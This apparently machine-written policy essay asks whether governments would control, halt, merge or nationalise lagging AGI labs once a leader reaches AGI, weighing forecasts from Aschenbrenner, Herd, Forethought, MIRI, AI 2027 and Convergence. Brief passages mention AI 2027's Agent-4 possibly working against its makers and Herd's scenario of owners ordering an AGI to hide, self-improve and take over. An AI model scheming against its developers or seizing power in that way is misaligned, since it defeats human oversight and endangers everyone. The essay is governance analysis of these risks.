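# Whether a government would control or halt lagging AI projects once a leading developer reaches AGI

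## The question and the choices open to a government

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as skilled people. Several companies in the United States and China are trying to build one, and they are so close to each other in progress that the first to succeed would probably have rivals only months behind. Governments would then have to decide whether to watch those rivals, secure them, close them, merge them into one project, or leave them alone.

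In a simple case, a US company reaches AGI. If nobody interfered, two other US companies would follow three months later, and a Chinese lab three months after them. Soon afterwards, some developer publishes an equally capable open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. These intervals are illustrative but realistic. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the US lab Anthropic, wrote in November 2026 that only a few months usually separate the US companies, and that their lead over Chinese models seldom exceeds six to twelve months, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

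The leading developer is the company or state project that reaches AGI first. A lagging project is any other project, at home or abroad, that would reach AGI later if left alone. The lag is the calendar time between the leading developer reaching AGI and the lagging project doing so, which is three months for the domestic rivals and six for the Chinese lab. Theft can eliminate the lag. A trained model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, and anyone who copies them has the model, however far behind their own research is.

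A three-month lead could matter a great deal if AGI systems accelerated AI research so much that each advance sped up the next, which writers on AI call an intelligence explosion. The lead might then grow into a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough for its holder to impose its will on all rivals. Whether that would happen is disputed, but the possibility is a large part of why anyone expects a government to care about the company in second place.

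This case involves two governments. Washington has authority over the leader and its two domestic rivals, and Beijing has authority over the Chinese lab. Nobody can recall copies of the open-weight model once it is online.

### Why AGI would have no clear date

In the example, the leader reaches AGI at a definite time. The time at which a real developer reaches AGI is unlikely to be so definite, and the launch of OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 shows why.

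OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, reported that the model scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 and described the benchmark as saturated. In ARC-AGI-3, an AI agent has to work out the rules and goals of unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions. People can solve all of the games. At the press briefing, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) quotes the remark from a reporter's account. When asked whether this was a formal declaration, Brockman replied that the term AGI no longer triggered anything in OpenAI's contract with Microsoft and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept".

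ARC Prize, the foundation that built the benchmark, disagreed. Its *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives two results for the same model, which differ because of the harness, the software that determines what a model remembers between moves and which tools it can use. Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard harness, which is the same for every company's model, and 99.9% with a harness that uses OpenAI's own memory features. The harness made more difference than the reasoning effort did. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7% in the second harness with its reasoning effort set to none, 34 points above its best result in the standard one. With the standard harness, the jump from OpenAI's previous model was still enormous, from 7.8% to 62.7%.

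ARC Prize said it was not claiming that Astra is AGI, and noted that it had said when it launched the benchmark that saturating it would not prove AGI. The games have fixed rules and closed goals, unlike the world. ARC Prize also expects a future AGI to solve the games under the standard harness, so on its view a perfect score there would be necessary for AGI but not sufficient. An official therefore could not rely on any score on the benchmark to show that AGI had arrived.

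The dispute over scores also reflects a dispute over how to define AGI. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* cites OpenAI's charter alongside the launch claims. The charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. ARC Prize defines it as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human. A system that needs vast amounts of training could meet the charter's definition but fail ARC Prize's because it learns slowly. Astra scored 41.4% on AutomationBench, a test of multi-step office workflows. The test has no obvious human pass mark, but the score fits poorly with the claim about "nearly all intellectual work".

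Prominent people did not agree either. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had called AGI "a very poorly defined term" days before, according to Hindustan Times' *GPT-6 Astra*. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, announced that AGI had arrived. The AI researcher Gary Marcus replied that Huang had offered neither evidence nor a definition, and that Astra met one or two of the ten points in Marcus's own definition, according to Business Today's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived' as OpenAI unveils GPT 6 Astra* (2026).

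It was not even clear which developer was ahead. In OpenAI's launch table, Astra scored well above Anthropic's Fable 5.1 on a set of very hard mathematics problems (97.6% to 87.8%) but below it on a broad index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis (61.2 to 65.7). The Next Web reports that *Fortune* found OpenAI had altered five published metrics after the launch.

No law depended on any of this. Constantin (2026) observed in *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* that the US review of models before release was voluntary and explicitly carried no power to require approval, and that Europe had no check before release.

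Officials may therefore act on a narrower development than AGI. The June 2026 Cairo Review essay *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* lists events that could push Washington towards firmer control, including a model crossing a widely recognised threshold in hacking, biology or autonomous research. It also warns that the start of AI self-improvement will not be a single moment like the first atomic test in 1945.

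In the example, the lag starts on the day the leader's system has the ability, but the government starts responding only when officials believe it does. If they spend three months arguing about harnesses and definitions, both domestic rivals will have AGI too, and there will be no lagging project left at home to control.

### The ladder of government action

A government that did want to act would have six broad options. In rough order of how much they take out of a company's hands, they do the following to a lagging project:

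1. Monitor it: the project has to report its training runs, test results and incidents, and otherwise carries on.
2. Impose security on it: the project has to guard its weights, staff and data centres against theft, at some cost in money and speed.
3. Control its releases: the project can go on training, but officials decide who may use the results and when.
4. Halt it: the project stops its frontier training or its use of its best models, because of an order or because the state has taken away something it needs.
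5. Consolidate it: the project's staff, chips or models move into another project, and it stops being a separate competitor.
6. Own it: the state takes ownership and full control of the company or its assets, which is nationalisation, and then decides whether the work goes on.

The order of these options is slightly misleading because it doesn't reflect how much each would slow a project. Government ownership is the most drastic option for shareholders, but it need not slow the project, since a government could buy a lagging lab and run it as a second team. A halt leaves the lab's owners in place but stops it from catching up. Asking only about nationalisation would therefore miss the halt, the option that matters most to the rivals.

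The US government has already used some of the milder options. President Biden's 2023 executive order used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct private industry for national defence, to make developers of powerful models report safety tests and large clusters of compute (the specialised chips and data centres that train and run AI models). President Trump's Super Intelligence Force, a task force he set up in October 2026, is considering going further. According to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, its charter includes the question of whether the law should require labs to report security breaches and attempts to bypass safeguards. The government also directed a temporary restriction on access to Anthropic's Fable 5, a model the company had judged ready for release, according to the Cairo Review essay.

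The accumulation of powers like these without a change of ownership is usually called soft nationalisation. The Cairo Review essay predicts that it will pass through an intermediate stage of "operational integration", with classified development work and priority access to AI hardware and power. That stage is aimed mainly at labs the state wants to use, but because chips and electricity are scarce, a government that directs them to the leader may halt a rival without ordering it to stop.

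The options also overlap. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin suggests that Congress could require companies to protect model weights from theft before they train more powerful models. This security rule would act as a halt for any lab that could not meet it.

A government can also apply different levels of control to different companies. It might move the leader's work into a secure facility and leave the two domestic rivals alone, or it might leave the leader free and stop the rivals. Halting only the leader for three months would let both domestic rivals catch up. Amodei made a similar point about Anthropic's decision in November 2026 to delay the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks. He called the delay substantial because the companies are so close together.

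### What a government could, would and should do

Arguments about this subject often confuse three questions. What a government *could* do depends on law, physical reach and time. Saying what it *would* do means forecasting how particular officials would act under pressure. What it *should* do depends on values and on which dangers one fears most.

Much of the writing on the topic addresses only whether a government should take control of AI. In *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (R Street Institute, 2026), Adam Thierer describes calls for state control of AI as the latest in a series that every major technological revolution has produced, and wants the country to reject them. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026), Ackerman likens AI to a weapon of mass destruction and wants it out of the hands of oligarchs. Either could be right without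 helping to predict what a government would do.

Public opinion is also a poor guide to what a government would do. Wiblin reports that four in five Americans want the government to keep AI safety rules even if they slow development. He adds that Trump opposes binding regulation and can veto it, and that overriding a veto takes 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House. After the November 2026 elections, the Democrats hold 56 Senate seats and at least 250 in the House, so they would need many Republican votes to override a veto.

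China shows that what a government could do to AI firms can differ greatly from what it would do. According to the Cairo Review essay, Beijing has far more coercive leverage over private firms than Washington has, but less need to seize them, because that leverage already lets it steer them through licences, procurement and the allocation of compute.

Arguments about what governments should do still have some bearing on the forecast, because officials listen to them. The same essay argues that whenever a lab's leader describes advanced AI as close to a weapon, he strengthens the case for exceptional state authority over labs like his own.

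### What would count as control or a halt

Almost any government action could be called "control", so a wrong forecast is easy to defend after the fact. Comparing forecasts requires tying them to events that an outsider could check.

Control here means a binding condition on a lagging project's security, training or releases, imposed by a statute, order or licence that the company cannot refuse without penalty. A duty to report is monitoring, not control. Voluntary promises don't count either, such as the safety principles that AI companies signed at the White House in late September 2026, which Trump described as "morally binding" according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). Informal pressure is harder to classify, but a fair rule is to count it as control when officials ask a company to hold back a model or a training run that the company had declared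 ready, and the company complies. By that standard, the restriction on Fable 5 was control of a release.

A halt means a project stops its frontier training, or stops using its best models even internally, because the state ordered it or cut off what it needs. The stop should begin before the project catches up with the leader and last at least three months. The three-month threshold is arbitrary, but it matches the domestic lag in the example and excludes short interruptions after an accident. Anthropic's delay would not count however long it lasted, because the company chose it. Amodei has called for rules that would block the training or deployment of models whose safety and security have not kept pace with their capabilities. Such a law would count as control once it bound a lagging project, and as a halt only if it stopped a training run for at least three months.

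Consolidation and nationalisation usually leave traces in share transfers, staff moves and data-centre contracts, but some of this could be secret. Many details of the Fable 5 episode remain classified or disputed, even though it was only a conflict over access. In the first weeks after AGI, a lack of news about a halt would therefore be weak evidence that none had happened.

The three main predictions differ on what the US government would do about the leader's two domestic rivals. The first is that it would take over the leading effort and either close the rivals or absorb them into a national project, a single AGI effort that the government runs or directs. The second is that it would place binding and growing controls on every frontier lab, including the leader, but close none of them. The third is that it would let the rivals keep running, with little beyond monitoring and voluntary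 agreements, until they also had AGI.

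## The prediction that the government would take over and close or absorb rivals

The prediction is based on how AGI would affect national power. If an AI system could out-research every human team, the country that held it could design weapons, break into networks and plan operations faster than any opponent. A government that believed this would want AGI under its own authority and would not want several private companies to have it too. In the running example, the two domestic rivals would therefore never reach AGI on their own.

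This expectation predates most of today's AI labs. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote that intelligence agencies did not seem to be looking hard for promising AI projects. He thought they would probably start once prestigious scientists commonly believed that superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, might be imminent. Carrigan (2023) quotes the passage in *Nick Bostrom’s curiously exaggerated expectations of government regulation of AI*.

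### The argument step by step

A full version of the argument runs as follows:

1. AGI changes the balance of power between states.
2. States take control of technologies that do that.
3. Inside its own borders, a government has the force to take control whatever a company wants.
4. Every additional AGI project is another place where someone could steal the system, misuse it or lose control of it.
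5. The government therefore secures the leader and stops everyone else.

Unlike earlier military technologies, AGI could invent new ones. If it could also improve itself, whoever had it first might keep the lead permanently. Many officials would see even a modest chance of falling permanently behind China as a good reason to intervene at home.

States tend to take control of such technologies, but their record of keeping them from others is mixed. They slowed the spread of nuclear weapons a great deal and of missile technology somewhat, but failed to contain cryptography. Training AGI takes huge data centres that, like nuclear weapons facilities, are hard to hide, which helps a government that wants to stop a lab. But a finished model is as easy to copy as encryption software.

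The easiest part of the prediction to defend is that a government could take control of AGI by force, without having built it. Seth Herd, who researches how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, argues in *Governments will take control of AGI before it’s ASI, right?* (2024) that this would take only "a couple of guys with guns" arriving at the company to say that the government wants a part in every consequential decision. (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence.) Moving the company abroad would only change which government could do this. Herd thinks politicians could easily miss what was happening until too late, but he doesn't believe that the whole national security establishment would.

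He doesn't expect formal nationalisation, which he considers too clumsy to be realistic, particularly if AGI comes soon. He has also described how government involvement might begin more gently. Two officials visit each leading lab and explain that their bosses would like to follow its progress. They say the arrangement is unofficial and everyone should hope it stays that way, because involving Congress or the president would turn it into a spectacle. They probably mention the legal consequences of refusing. As AGI comes closer, the government already has people who know the labs and can move from monitoring to control by turning its requests into orders.

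One reader objected that technology companies carry politicians' messages and influence what voters see, so a government could hardly prepare a takeover in secret. Herd replied that this influence might protect Google and Meta but not OpenAI or Anthropic, which don't control media, and that existing security law would probably make secret preparation unnecessary. His legal claim is weak, since he says he checked it with a chatbot. His practical argument is stronger, because a government can locate a lab's staff, leaders and data centres, and a company could escape a determined government only if its AI advanced extremely fast.

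Herd is least sure about timing. He has met alignment researchers who are certain that the government won't intervene soon enough to matter, and others who are equally certain that it will. He leaves open both this question and whether government control would be good. In the example, the government would have to act in less than three months to affect the two domestic rivals, so informal visits that took a year to lead to orders would come too late for both.

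### Forecasts of a government project

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known forecast of a takeover in June 2024. In *IV. The Project*, a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness*, he wrote that after a couple more leaps in capability like those of 2023, everyone would see that AGI was close and superintelligence not far behind. The US government would then be "at the helm" in one way or another. The leading labs would merge "voluntarily", Congress would spend trillions on chips and power, and democracies would form a coalition. The quotation marks around "voluntarily" are Aschenbrenner's, evidently because he expects that the labs could not really refuse.

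He bases this prediction on two claims, that a startup is not equipped to run the country's most important defence project and that private labs have no hope of resisting all-out espionage without the government's help. The second claim has independent support. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) cites a finding by the think tank RAND that stopping a well-resourced state from stealing model weights may be impossible without government assistance. But this is a reason for the government to protect labs, and it could protect three companies as well as one, though at greater expense.

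The forecast also depends on officials, company leaders and Congress all recognizing at about the same time that AGI is near. The argument over what GPT-6 Astra's scores meant suggests that this may not happen. The leading US labs were still separate competitors in late 2026, but that doesn't refute Aschenbrenner, because he ties the merger to general recognition of AGI and not to a date. The lack of a date also makes his forecast hard to test before the event.

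The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence* says that Aschenbrenner "both calls for and expects" a new version of the Manhattan Project, the wartime US programme that built the first atomic bombs. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, also recommended a similar programme to race to AGI. Such a programme would not have to close any companies, since the government could pay several of them to take part.

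Securing a merged project would also take work. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) draws on twelve months of research into how the United States could set up such a project, including interviews with more than 100 people, among them special forces operators, former state hackers, lab executives and data-centre builders. It concludes that setting up and securing the project "wouldn't be easy". If the government began only after the leader had AGI, domestic rivals could well catch up before the merged project had a secure building.

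Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, also predicts government control, but for different reasons. In *AGI and World Government* (2026), it considers whether the first project to build AGI could become a de facto world government, and judges a private company the least likely to do so. The company's own government starts with far more hard power and can watch what the company does. Once the company is clearly becoming extremely powerful, the government can use or threaten force to take control. So if a private company reaches AGI first, Forethought expects a government-led project anyway, set up hastily and without other countries.

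This is a good argument about the leader. Its only premise about motive is that governments don't let private organizations on their territory become stronger than the state, and few governments ever have. However, Forethought holds the note's wider conclusions weakly and describes the work as unfinished. It also allows for a very different future in which AI progress meets bottlenecks, competitors soon catch up and governments respond to AGI calmly. The argument also barely covers the company in second place. Once that company became equally powerful, the government would have the same reason to intervene, but it could take control of the company and let it keep working.

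*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) describes four possible responses to advanced AI. The paper comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that regards advanced AI as a likely cause of human extinction. In one of the four responses, the "US National Project", the government takes increasingly direct control of AI development at home and tries to stop other countries from advancing. It could nationalise the developers, start its own project or form a partnership with companies. To succeed, Barnett and Scher write, it would probably have to prevent unauthorised development, for instance by "absorbing friendly AI projects and blocking adversaries".

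Absorbing the two domestic rivals in the example would probably start with an offer. Barnett and Scher list the inducements a government could use: money, help with security, more compute and better data, less bureaucracy, and an appeal to patriotism, backed by legal requirements. They give two reasons to combine the labs. A single project could move faster and lengthen its lead, leaving more time for caution. Centralisation might also be crucial for the state to keep its monopoly on violence once AI systems can do much of what armies and police do.

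They think the US government will likely pursue a strategy of this kind, and they strongly advise against it. Wishful thinking can't explain their forecast, then, though people who campaign against a danger can also overestimate it. Their forecast also covers more than the closing of rivals. They say the government might centralise every domestic lab or might simply back one champion. They leave open whether a national project would contain one effort or several, and they list the likelihood of centralising the domestic developers as a question that still needs research.

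### How the government could close a rival

*AI 2027* (2025), a month-by-month scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and three co-authors, gives the most detailed picture of US rivals shutting down. It follows OpenBrain, a fictional US company that leads the field, and its Chinese competitor, DeepCent.

AI 2027 describes a scenario in which, in August 2027, OpenBrain's AI systems are speeding up its research about 25 times and its Chinese rival, DeepCent, is two months behind. The White House draws up a contingency plan in case the American lead comes under threat. Under the plan, the government would use the Defense Production Act to take the trailing companies' data centres and give them to OpenBrain. This would raise OpenBrain's share of the world's AI compute from 20% to 50%, compared with DeepCent's 10%.

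In October a leaked memo reveals that OpenBrain's newest system, Agent-4, may be working against its makers. The government responds by expanding its contract with OpenBrain and setting up an Oversight Committee of officials and company leaders. It considers replacing the chief executive but backs off when employees protest. The government now has a large part in running OpenBrain, and the trailing companies are still operating.

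The story then splits into two endings. In the slowdown ending, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down and reassess. OpenBrain shuts down Agent-4 and trains a more transparent system, which speeds up research about 20-fold, compared with 70-fold for Agent-4. DeepCent starts to close the gap. In November the president negotiates with the other US companies, whose leaders want to keep their power and trust OpenBrain's safety record much less than OpenBrain does. They agree to support a form of soft nationalisation in return for concessions, including a place in the project. The president then uses the Defense Production Act to effectively shut down the AGI projects of the top five trailing US companies and sell most of their compute to OpenBrain.

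OpenBrain's share of the world's compute rises to 50%, five times DeepCent's. US companies hold about 70%, but the other 20 percentage points are in small clusters, in critical uses or in places that are too hard to secure. The Oversight Committee supervises the merged project and now includes five to ten technology executives and five to ten officials, among them the president. By the definitions used here, this is both a halt and a consolidation. The scenario's term for it is soft nationalisation.

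The deal depends heavily on the consent of the rival companies. In a note to the passage, Kokotajlo and colleagues explain that the companies' leaders make it politically and legally possible by cooperating. They file no lawsuits and accept token payments for their compute instead of holding out for astronomical ones. In exchange, they and many of their staff join OpenBrain. If even one of the five refused, the president would face a court case while DeepCent caught up.

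In the scenario, the government closes the rivals because the president wants their chips, as OpenBrain has slowed down and needs to stay ahead of China. This reason is also narrower than the general argument for a takeover, which includes the risk that rivals might lose control of an AI system or let spies steal one. The motive is believable. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, estimated in *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get* that pooling compute under one organisation would by itself bring the growth of training runs forward by about a year. That is twice the Chinese lab's lag in the example, so a government that feared losing its lead would have a strong reason to take over the domestic rivals' data centres.

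*AI 2027* deserves different weight as a forecast depending on which ending is cited. It says that it aims at predictive accuracy and is not a recommendation. Its authors first wrote the ending in which the race continues, as the course that seemed most plausible to them. They then wrote the slowdown ending, as the likeliest way to reach a future in which humans remain in control. The US companies merge only in the slowdown ending, so the authors thought a merger plausible enough for the White House to plan for, but not part of the most likely course of events. Alexander, in *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, adds that they don't expect full nationalisation. He compares the companies' likely position to that of uranium miners, which governments watch closely but do not necessarily own.

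A government could also stop its rivals without the bargain, and Hastings-Woodhouse outlines how. The Defense Production Act lets the executive compel companies to accept contracts that serve the national defence, and the president control the distribution of materials, services and facilities essential to that effort. A government project could use those powers to claim so much of the country's advanced compute that nobody else had enough for a frontier training run. The other labs would keep their owners, offices and staff, and the government would not need to order them to stop.

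She takes no position on whether the government will or should centralise AGI development, and her recommendations are about making such a project safer if it happens. She also warns that although a literal reading of the law seems to permit the manoeuvre, its feasibility is disputed, especially without approval from Congress or the courts. A training ban would also leave rivals with the models they had already trained. The models of a rival three months behind the leader might be very nearly AGI. To stop the rival from using them to speed up its own research, the government would have to take away the compute that runs the models as well as the compute that trains them, which would also cut off the rival's paying customers.

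### Why controlling the leader need not mean closing its rivals

The works that support this prediction agree about the leader much more than they agree about its rivals.

| Source | Kind of claim | What happens to the trailing US companies |
|---|---|---|
| Herd | Forecast, with doubts about timing | The government takes a part in the decisions of AGI companies; nobody has to close |
| Aschenbrenner | Forecast and recommendation | The leading labs merge |
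| Forethought | Tentative forecast | No prediction |
| Barnett and Scher | Scenario they think likely and advise against | They join a central project, or the government backs one champion |
| *AI 2027* | Scenario; the merger is in the ending its authors thought less plausible | Five AGI projects shut down and most of their compute goes to the leader |
| Hastings-Woodhouse | Hypothetical, with no view on likelihood | They could lose the compute they need for training |

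Only Aschenbrenner plainly predicts that the leading labs will stop being separate, and he also wants it most. The others either allow for a milder outcome or say closure could happen under certain conditions.

The argument is weakest where it moves from securing the leader to stopping everyone else. Officials might want to control the leader to keep out foreign spies, to get AGI for the armed forces, or to prevent a company from becoming stronger than the state. They could pursue all of these aims at three labs at once through guards, inspectors and contract terms. The armed visits Herd describes could be made to all three within a week. Closing the rivals would achieve something more, but the government would face lawsuits, furious investors and researchers who might resign rather than work for a competitor. It would also have no alternative if the leader's project failed. In *AI 2027*,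 even an attempt to replace one chief executive leads to a staff revolt.

In the same scenario, these are separate decisions. The government takes a role in running the leader in October because of a safety scandal, and closes the rivals in November because of a shortage of compute. If OpenBrain had kept its lead over DeepCent, the government would have had no reason to take the second step.

A takeover would therefore lead to closure only if officials also believed, for example, that the leader couldn't stay ahead of China without its rivals' chips, or that a second and third AGI project would be dangerous however closely the government supervised them. It is easy to imagine officials in Washington believing that it needs the chips, but whether they would be right depends on how far ahead the leader is. The claim that more projects would be dangerous even under close supervision needs a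 separate argument.

### The argument for fewer projects

In *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* (2024), Herd argues that the spread of AGI would be dangerous even if alignment works, in the sense that AGI systems follow their owners' orders. Each new AGI would have an owner who could order it to hide, improve itself and take over. Herd compares the situation to a prisoner's dilemma with many players and only one round. Everyone would be better off if nobody attacked, but whoever attacks first probably wins, so it is dangerous to wait. Decent people would hesitate to give such an order, so the worst owner would probably move first. Herd thinks humanity could survive a handful of superintelligent systems in the hands of a few governments, though not indefinitely. He points out that the nuclear standoff, which the world has survived so far, has had only nine participants.

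The number of projects matters because each one adds a chance of catastrophe. Suppose that each project has a 5% chance per year of a catastrophic theft, misuse or loss of control, and that the risks are independent. The chance of at least one catastrophe in a given year among *n* projects is then 1 − 0.95ⁿ, which is 5% for one project and about 14% for three. The 5% is invented, but for any small risk, three projects are nearly three times as likely as one to have a catastrophe.

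If government security cut each lab's risk to 1.5%, three supervised labs would together have a risk of about 4.4%, less than that of one unsupervised lab. Closing two of the three would lower the total to 1.5%, but officials would have to decide whether that reduction of about three percentage points justified the lawsuits and the loss of two working labs.

The arithmetic could mislead in two ways. Merging labs could make the surviving project riskier, since it would be a bigger target and would have no rival to expose its mistakes. In their notes on DeepCent, which China centralises early in the story, Kokotajlo and colleagues observe that centralisation brought better security sooner but also more risk from a single point of failure. The labs' risks may also not be independent. If alignment fails because nobody knows how to do it, it will probably fail in the same way at every lab, so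 one project could be as dangerous as three.

Barnett and Scher's ratings support this. They compare a single national project with continued light regulation, and rate the risk of misuse as low under the national project and high under light regulation. They rate the risk of losing control of AI as high under both. They rate the risks of war and of the permanent entrenchment of bad values or an authoritarian regime as high under the national project and medium under light regulation. These ratings are judgements, not measurements, but they come from people who worry a great deal about proliferation. They also think a single project would make it easier for a government to stop AI development later, because it would have fewer developers to deal with.

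The argument also depends on what happens outside the government's reach. If each of the four projects in the example carried a 5% annual risk, closing the domestic rivals would cut the total annual risk from about 19% to about 10%. But if somebody then published the open-weight model, and a thousand people or groups ran it, each with only a 0.5% chance of causing a catastrophe, the risk from them alone would be over 99%. Closing two American companies would then make almost no difference. The closures might still gain a few months, but their value would depend on whether the leader could use that time to stop the others or build defences against them.

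A commenter on Herd's essay argued that his premises undermine each other. If the first attack wins, the first owner of an AGI can also use it to stop everyone else from building one, so there will be no long period with many owners. Herd answered that such an act could succeed and still be bloody and dangerous, so cautious owners might delay it until it was even more dangerous.

His answer is much weaker for a government dealing with domestic companies. The US government would need sabotage or war to stop a Chinese lab that refused to cooperate, but it could stop two American labs with court orders and federal agents. Closing domestic rivals is by far the easiest way for a government to reduce the number of AGI projects, so a frightened administration may do it even if it solves only part of the problem.

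Fear of the rivals themselves is still the less likely motive. To act on it, officials would have to see two American companies, already under federal guard, as about as dangerous as China. If the leader were short of chips and losing ground to a Chinese competitor, officials would have a simpler reason to act, and the leader's executives would readily explain it to them.

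## The prediction that the government would control every lab without closing any

A government can require guards and inspectors at AI companies, and have a say in how AGI is used, without owning the companies. Some forecasters therefore expect Washington to put the leading developer and both its domestic rivals under binding controls, tighten these as AI becomes more capable, and let all three stay in business.

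The research group Convergence Analysis developed the basis for this forecast in 2024, partly in reply to Aschenbrenner. Its researchers thought a single government-run project was one of many possible outcomes, and not the most likely. They defined soft nationalisation as a wide-ranging set of policy levers that a government can use to gain control over the direction, impact and applications of a private industry. They expected the US government to use more of these levers as its security concerns grew, and thought that combinations of them would satisfy those concerns "in nearly all scenarios", with full nationalisation as a last resort.

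They made this prediction for three reasons. By their count, frontier AI already had more than $1 trillion of private funding and tens of thousands of participants, which made it unlike nuclear research or any industry a government had nationalised. A takeover would also remove the competition that many US policymakers credit for the country's lead. And the government probably wants only certain kinds of control, such as over cyberattacks, weapons development and China's access to the technology, which it can have without owning a lab.

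They also assumed, more importantly for the rivals, that the United States would not choose to slow frontier AI unless an international agreement also bound countries such as China. If so, officials would be unlikely to halt two of the three leading US labs as a precaution. But they might halt those labs to give their chips to the leader, which would not necessarily slow US AI development overall.

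### What the levers would do to a lab three months behind

Convergence lists thirteen sets of levers, covering management, operations, security and finance. Most sets run from ordinary regulation to something close to state control. The researchers don't ask how each lever would affect a company in second place, and some of the milder-looking ones could hurt such a company badly.

A permanent government liaison would hardly delay a rival lab. The liaison would be an official with broad access who works inside the lab, as resident inspectors do at nuclear power plants. The rival would still reach AGI three months after the leader, but the liaison could tell Washington roughly when to expect it, which would make it much easier to prevent.

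Pre-approval of large training runs could affect two companies that were equally far behind very differently, depending on their schedules. If a company's final run had already started, a rule about new runs would not affect it. If the run was about to start, a 60-day review would delay the company's AGI from month three to month five.

Requiring security clearances could seriously set back a lagging lab. A clearance can take months, and some foreign researchers might never get one. If staff had to stop work while they waited, the lab would lose much of its team during the months it needed to catch up. The leader would lose people too, but it would already have a system that could do nearly all of their intellectual work.

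The government could also require a company to give it a golden share, a special share that carries a veto over major decisions. The share would have no immediate effect, but officials could later use the veto to block a single training run at that company without making a rule for the whole industry.

The list also includes merging key labs into a federal agency and banning training runs above a set size, so soft nationalisation as Convergence describes it is compatible with closing rivals, provided the state doesn't take full ownership. One reader complained that the milder levers, such as government contracts and some forms of oversight, hardly count as soft nationalisation, and Convergence agreed about many of the individual levers. The claim that every lab would stay open is narrower than the idea of soft nationalisation and easier to test.

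In one of Convergence's three illustrative scenarios, the government does stop the leader's rivals. In 2035 a biotech startup finds that its AI method for developing vaccines also makes it easy to design extremely lethal viruses, which more than 100 labs worldwide could then produce. The government buys the startup outright, bans private research into the method nationwide and requires licences for related work. The researchers don't claim this is likely. But officials might also decide that no private company should have AGI. They would then buy the leader and ban the two domestic rivals from reproducing its work.

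### The staged path from monitoring to takeover

The Cairo Review essay of June 2026 puts the levers in a likely order for the United States:

1. Visibility: labs report training runs, large computing clusters and incidents, submit models for evaluation and meet security requirements.
2. Conditional permission: officials gain access to frontier training runs and a say over some releases, over who may use a model, and over dangerous capabilities in hacking and biology.
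3. Operational integration: labs do classified work in secure facilities and come to depend on defence contracts, while the government directs computing capacity and grants priority access to hardware and power.

Hard nationalisation becomes a serious option only if these stages fail to satisfy the government, or after a crisis.

In late 2026 the United States had much of the first stage in place, largely through voluntary agreements that covered more than a single leading developer. In May the Commerce Department announced agreements to test powerful models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). An executive order in June created a voluntary 30-day channel for giving officials access to new models before release, but rejected licensing.

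Stronger measures were still proposals. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Representative Lori Trahan was reworking the FRONTIER Act bill to require audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors. A business leaders' group wanted the government to have authority to halt the deployment of catastrophically risky models, which would not by itself stop a lagging lab from training.

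The Cairo Review essay names four triggers that could move Washington to operational integration or beyond:

- A model crosses a widely recognised threshold in hacking, biology, autonomous research or strategic planning.
- Officials lose visibility, because they learn about a major training run or a jump in capability too late or cannot evaluate it independently.
- The armed forces become dependent on frontier models, and the state demands assured access and the right to override the company.
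- A geopolitical shock, such as a Chinese breakthrough, appears to threaten the US advantage.

The leader would normally be the first to cross a capability threshold, but officials busy watching it could easily lose track of what a lagging lab was doing. Military dependence on AI gives the government a reason to keep the leader's rivals in business, because a buyer with only one supplier has little leverage. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic in early 2026 over military uses of its models showed why officials might want an alternative. A Chinese breakthrough could instead give the government a reason to close the rivals, because their chips would become more valuable to the leader.

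The essay also explains why Washington would avoid a direct takeover for as long as possible. The labs have cloud contracts, chip and energy deals, corporate customers and consumer platforms. Seizing one would raise questions about compensation, liability, intellectual property, competition law and the constitution that officials could not resolve quickly. Compensation has since become a bigger problem. Anthropic's stock market debut on 19 November 2026 raised $81 billion, the most of any public offering on record, according to WPXI. There is also political resistance. When Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a one-time 50% tax on the largest AI firms, payable in shares, President Trump's former AI adviser David Sacks attacked it as nationalisation, Fortune (2026) reports.

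The essay favours a comparison with the defence industry. The labs would stay privately owned but have classified projects, staff with security clearances, reporting duties and an obligation to serve the government first in a crisis. This fits the forecast that rivals would survive, because a defence ministry generally has good reasons to keep more than one supplier.

Most of these objections to a takeover apply less strongly to closing a rival lab, so a government could find nationalisation unattractive and still close one. A government that shut down a lab's AGI work would not have to run the lab, answer for its products or decide who owned its inventions. It would still face compensation claims and angry customers. If the lab belonged to a company such as Google, officials would also have to separate its frontier research from the rest of the business.

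### How the same control falls on the leader and its rivals

Writers on soft nationalisation mostly treat the labs as one group. How a control affects the leader's rivals depends on whether it binds every lab equally, applies only above a certain capability, or rations compute.

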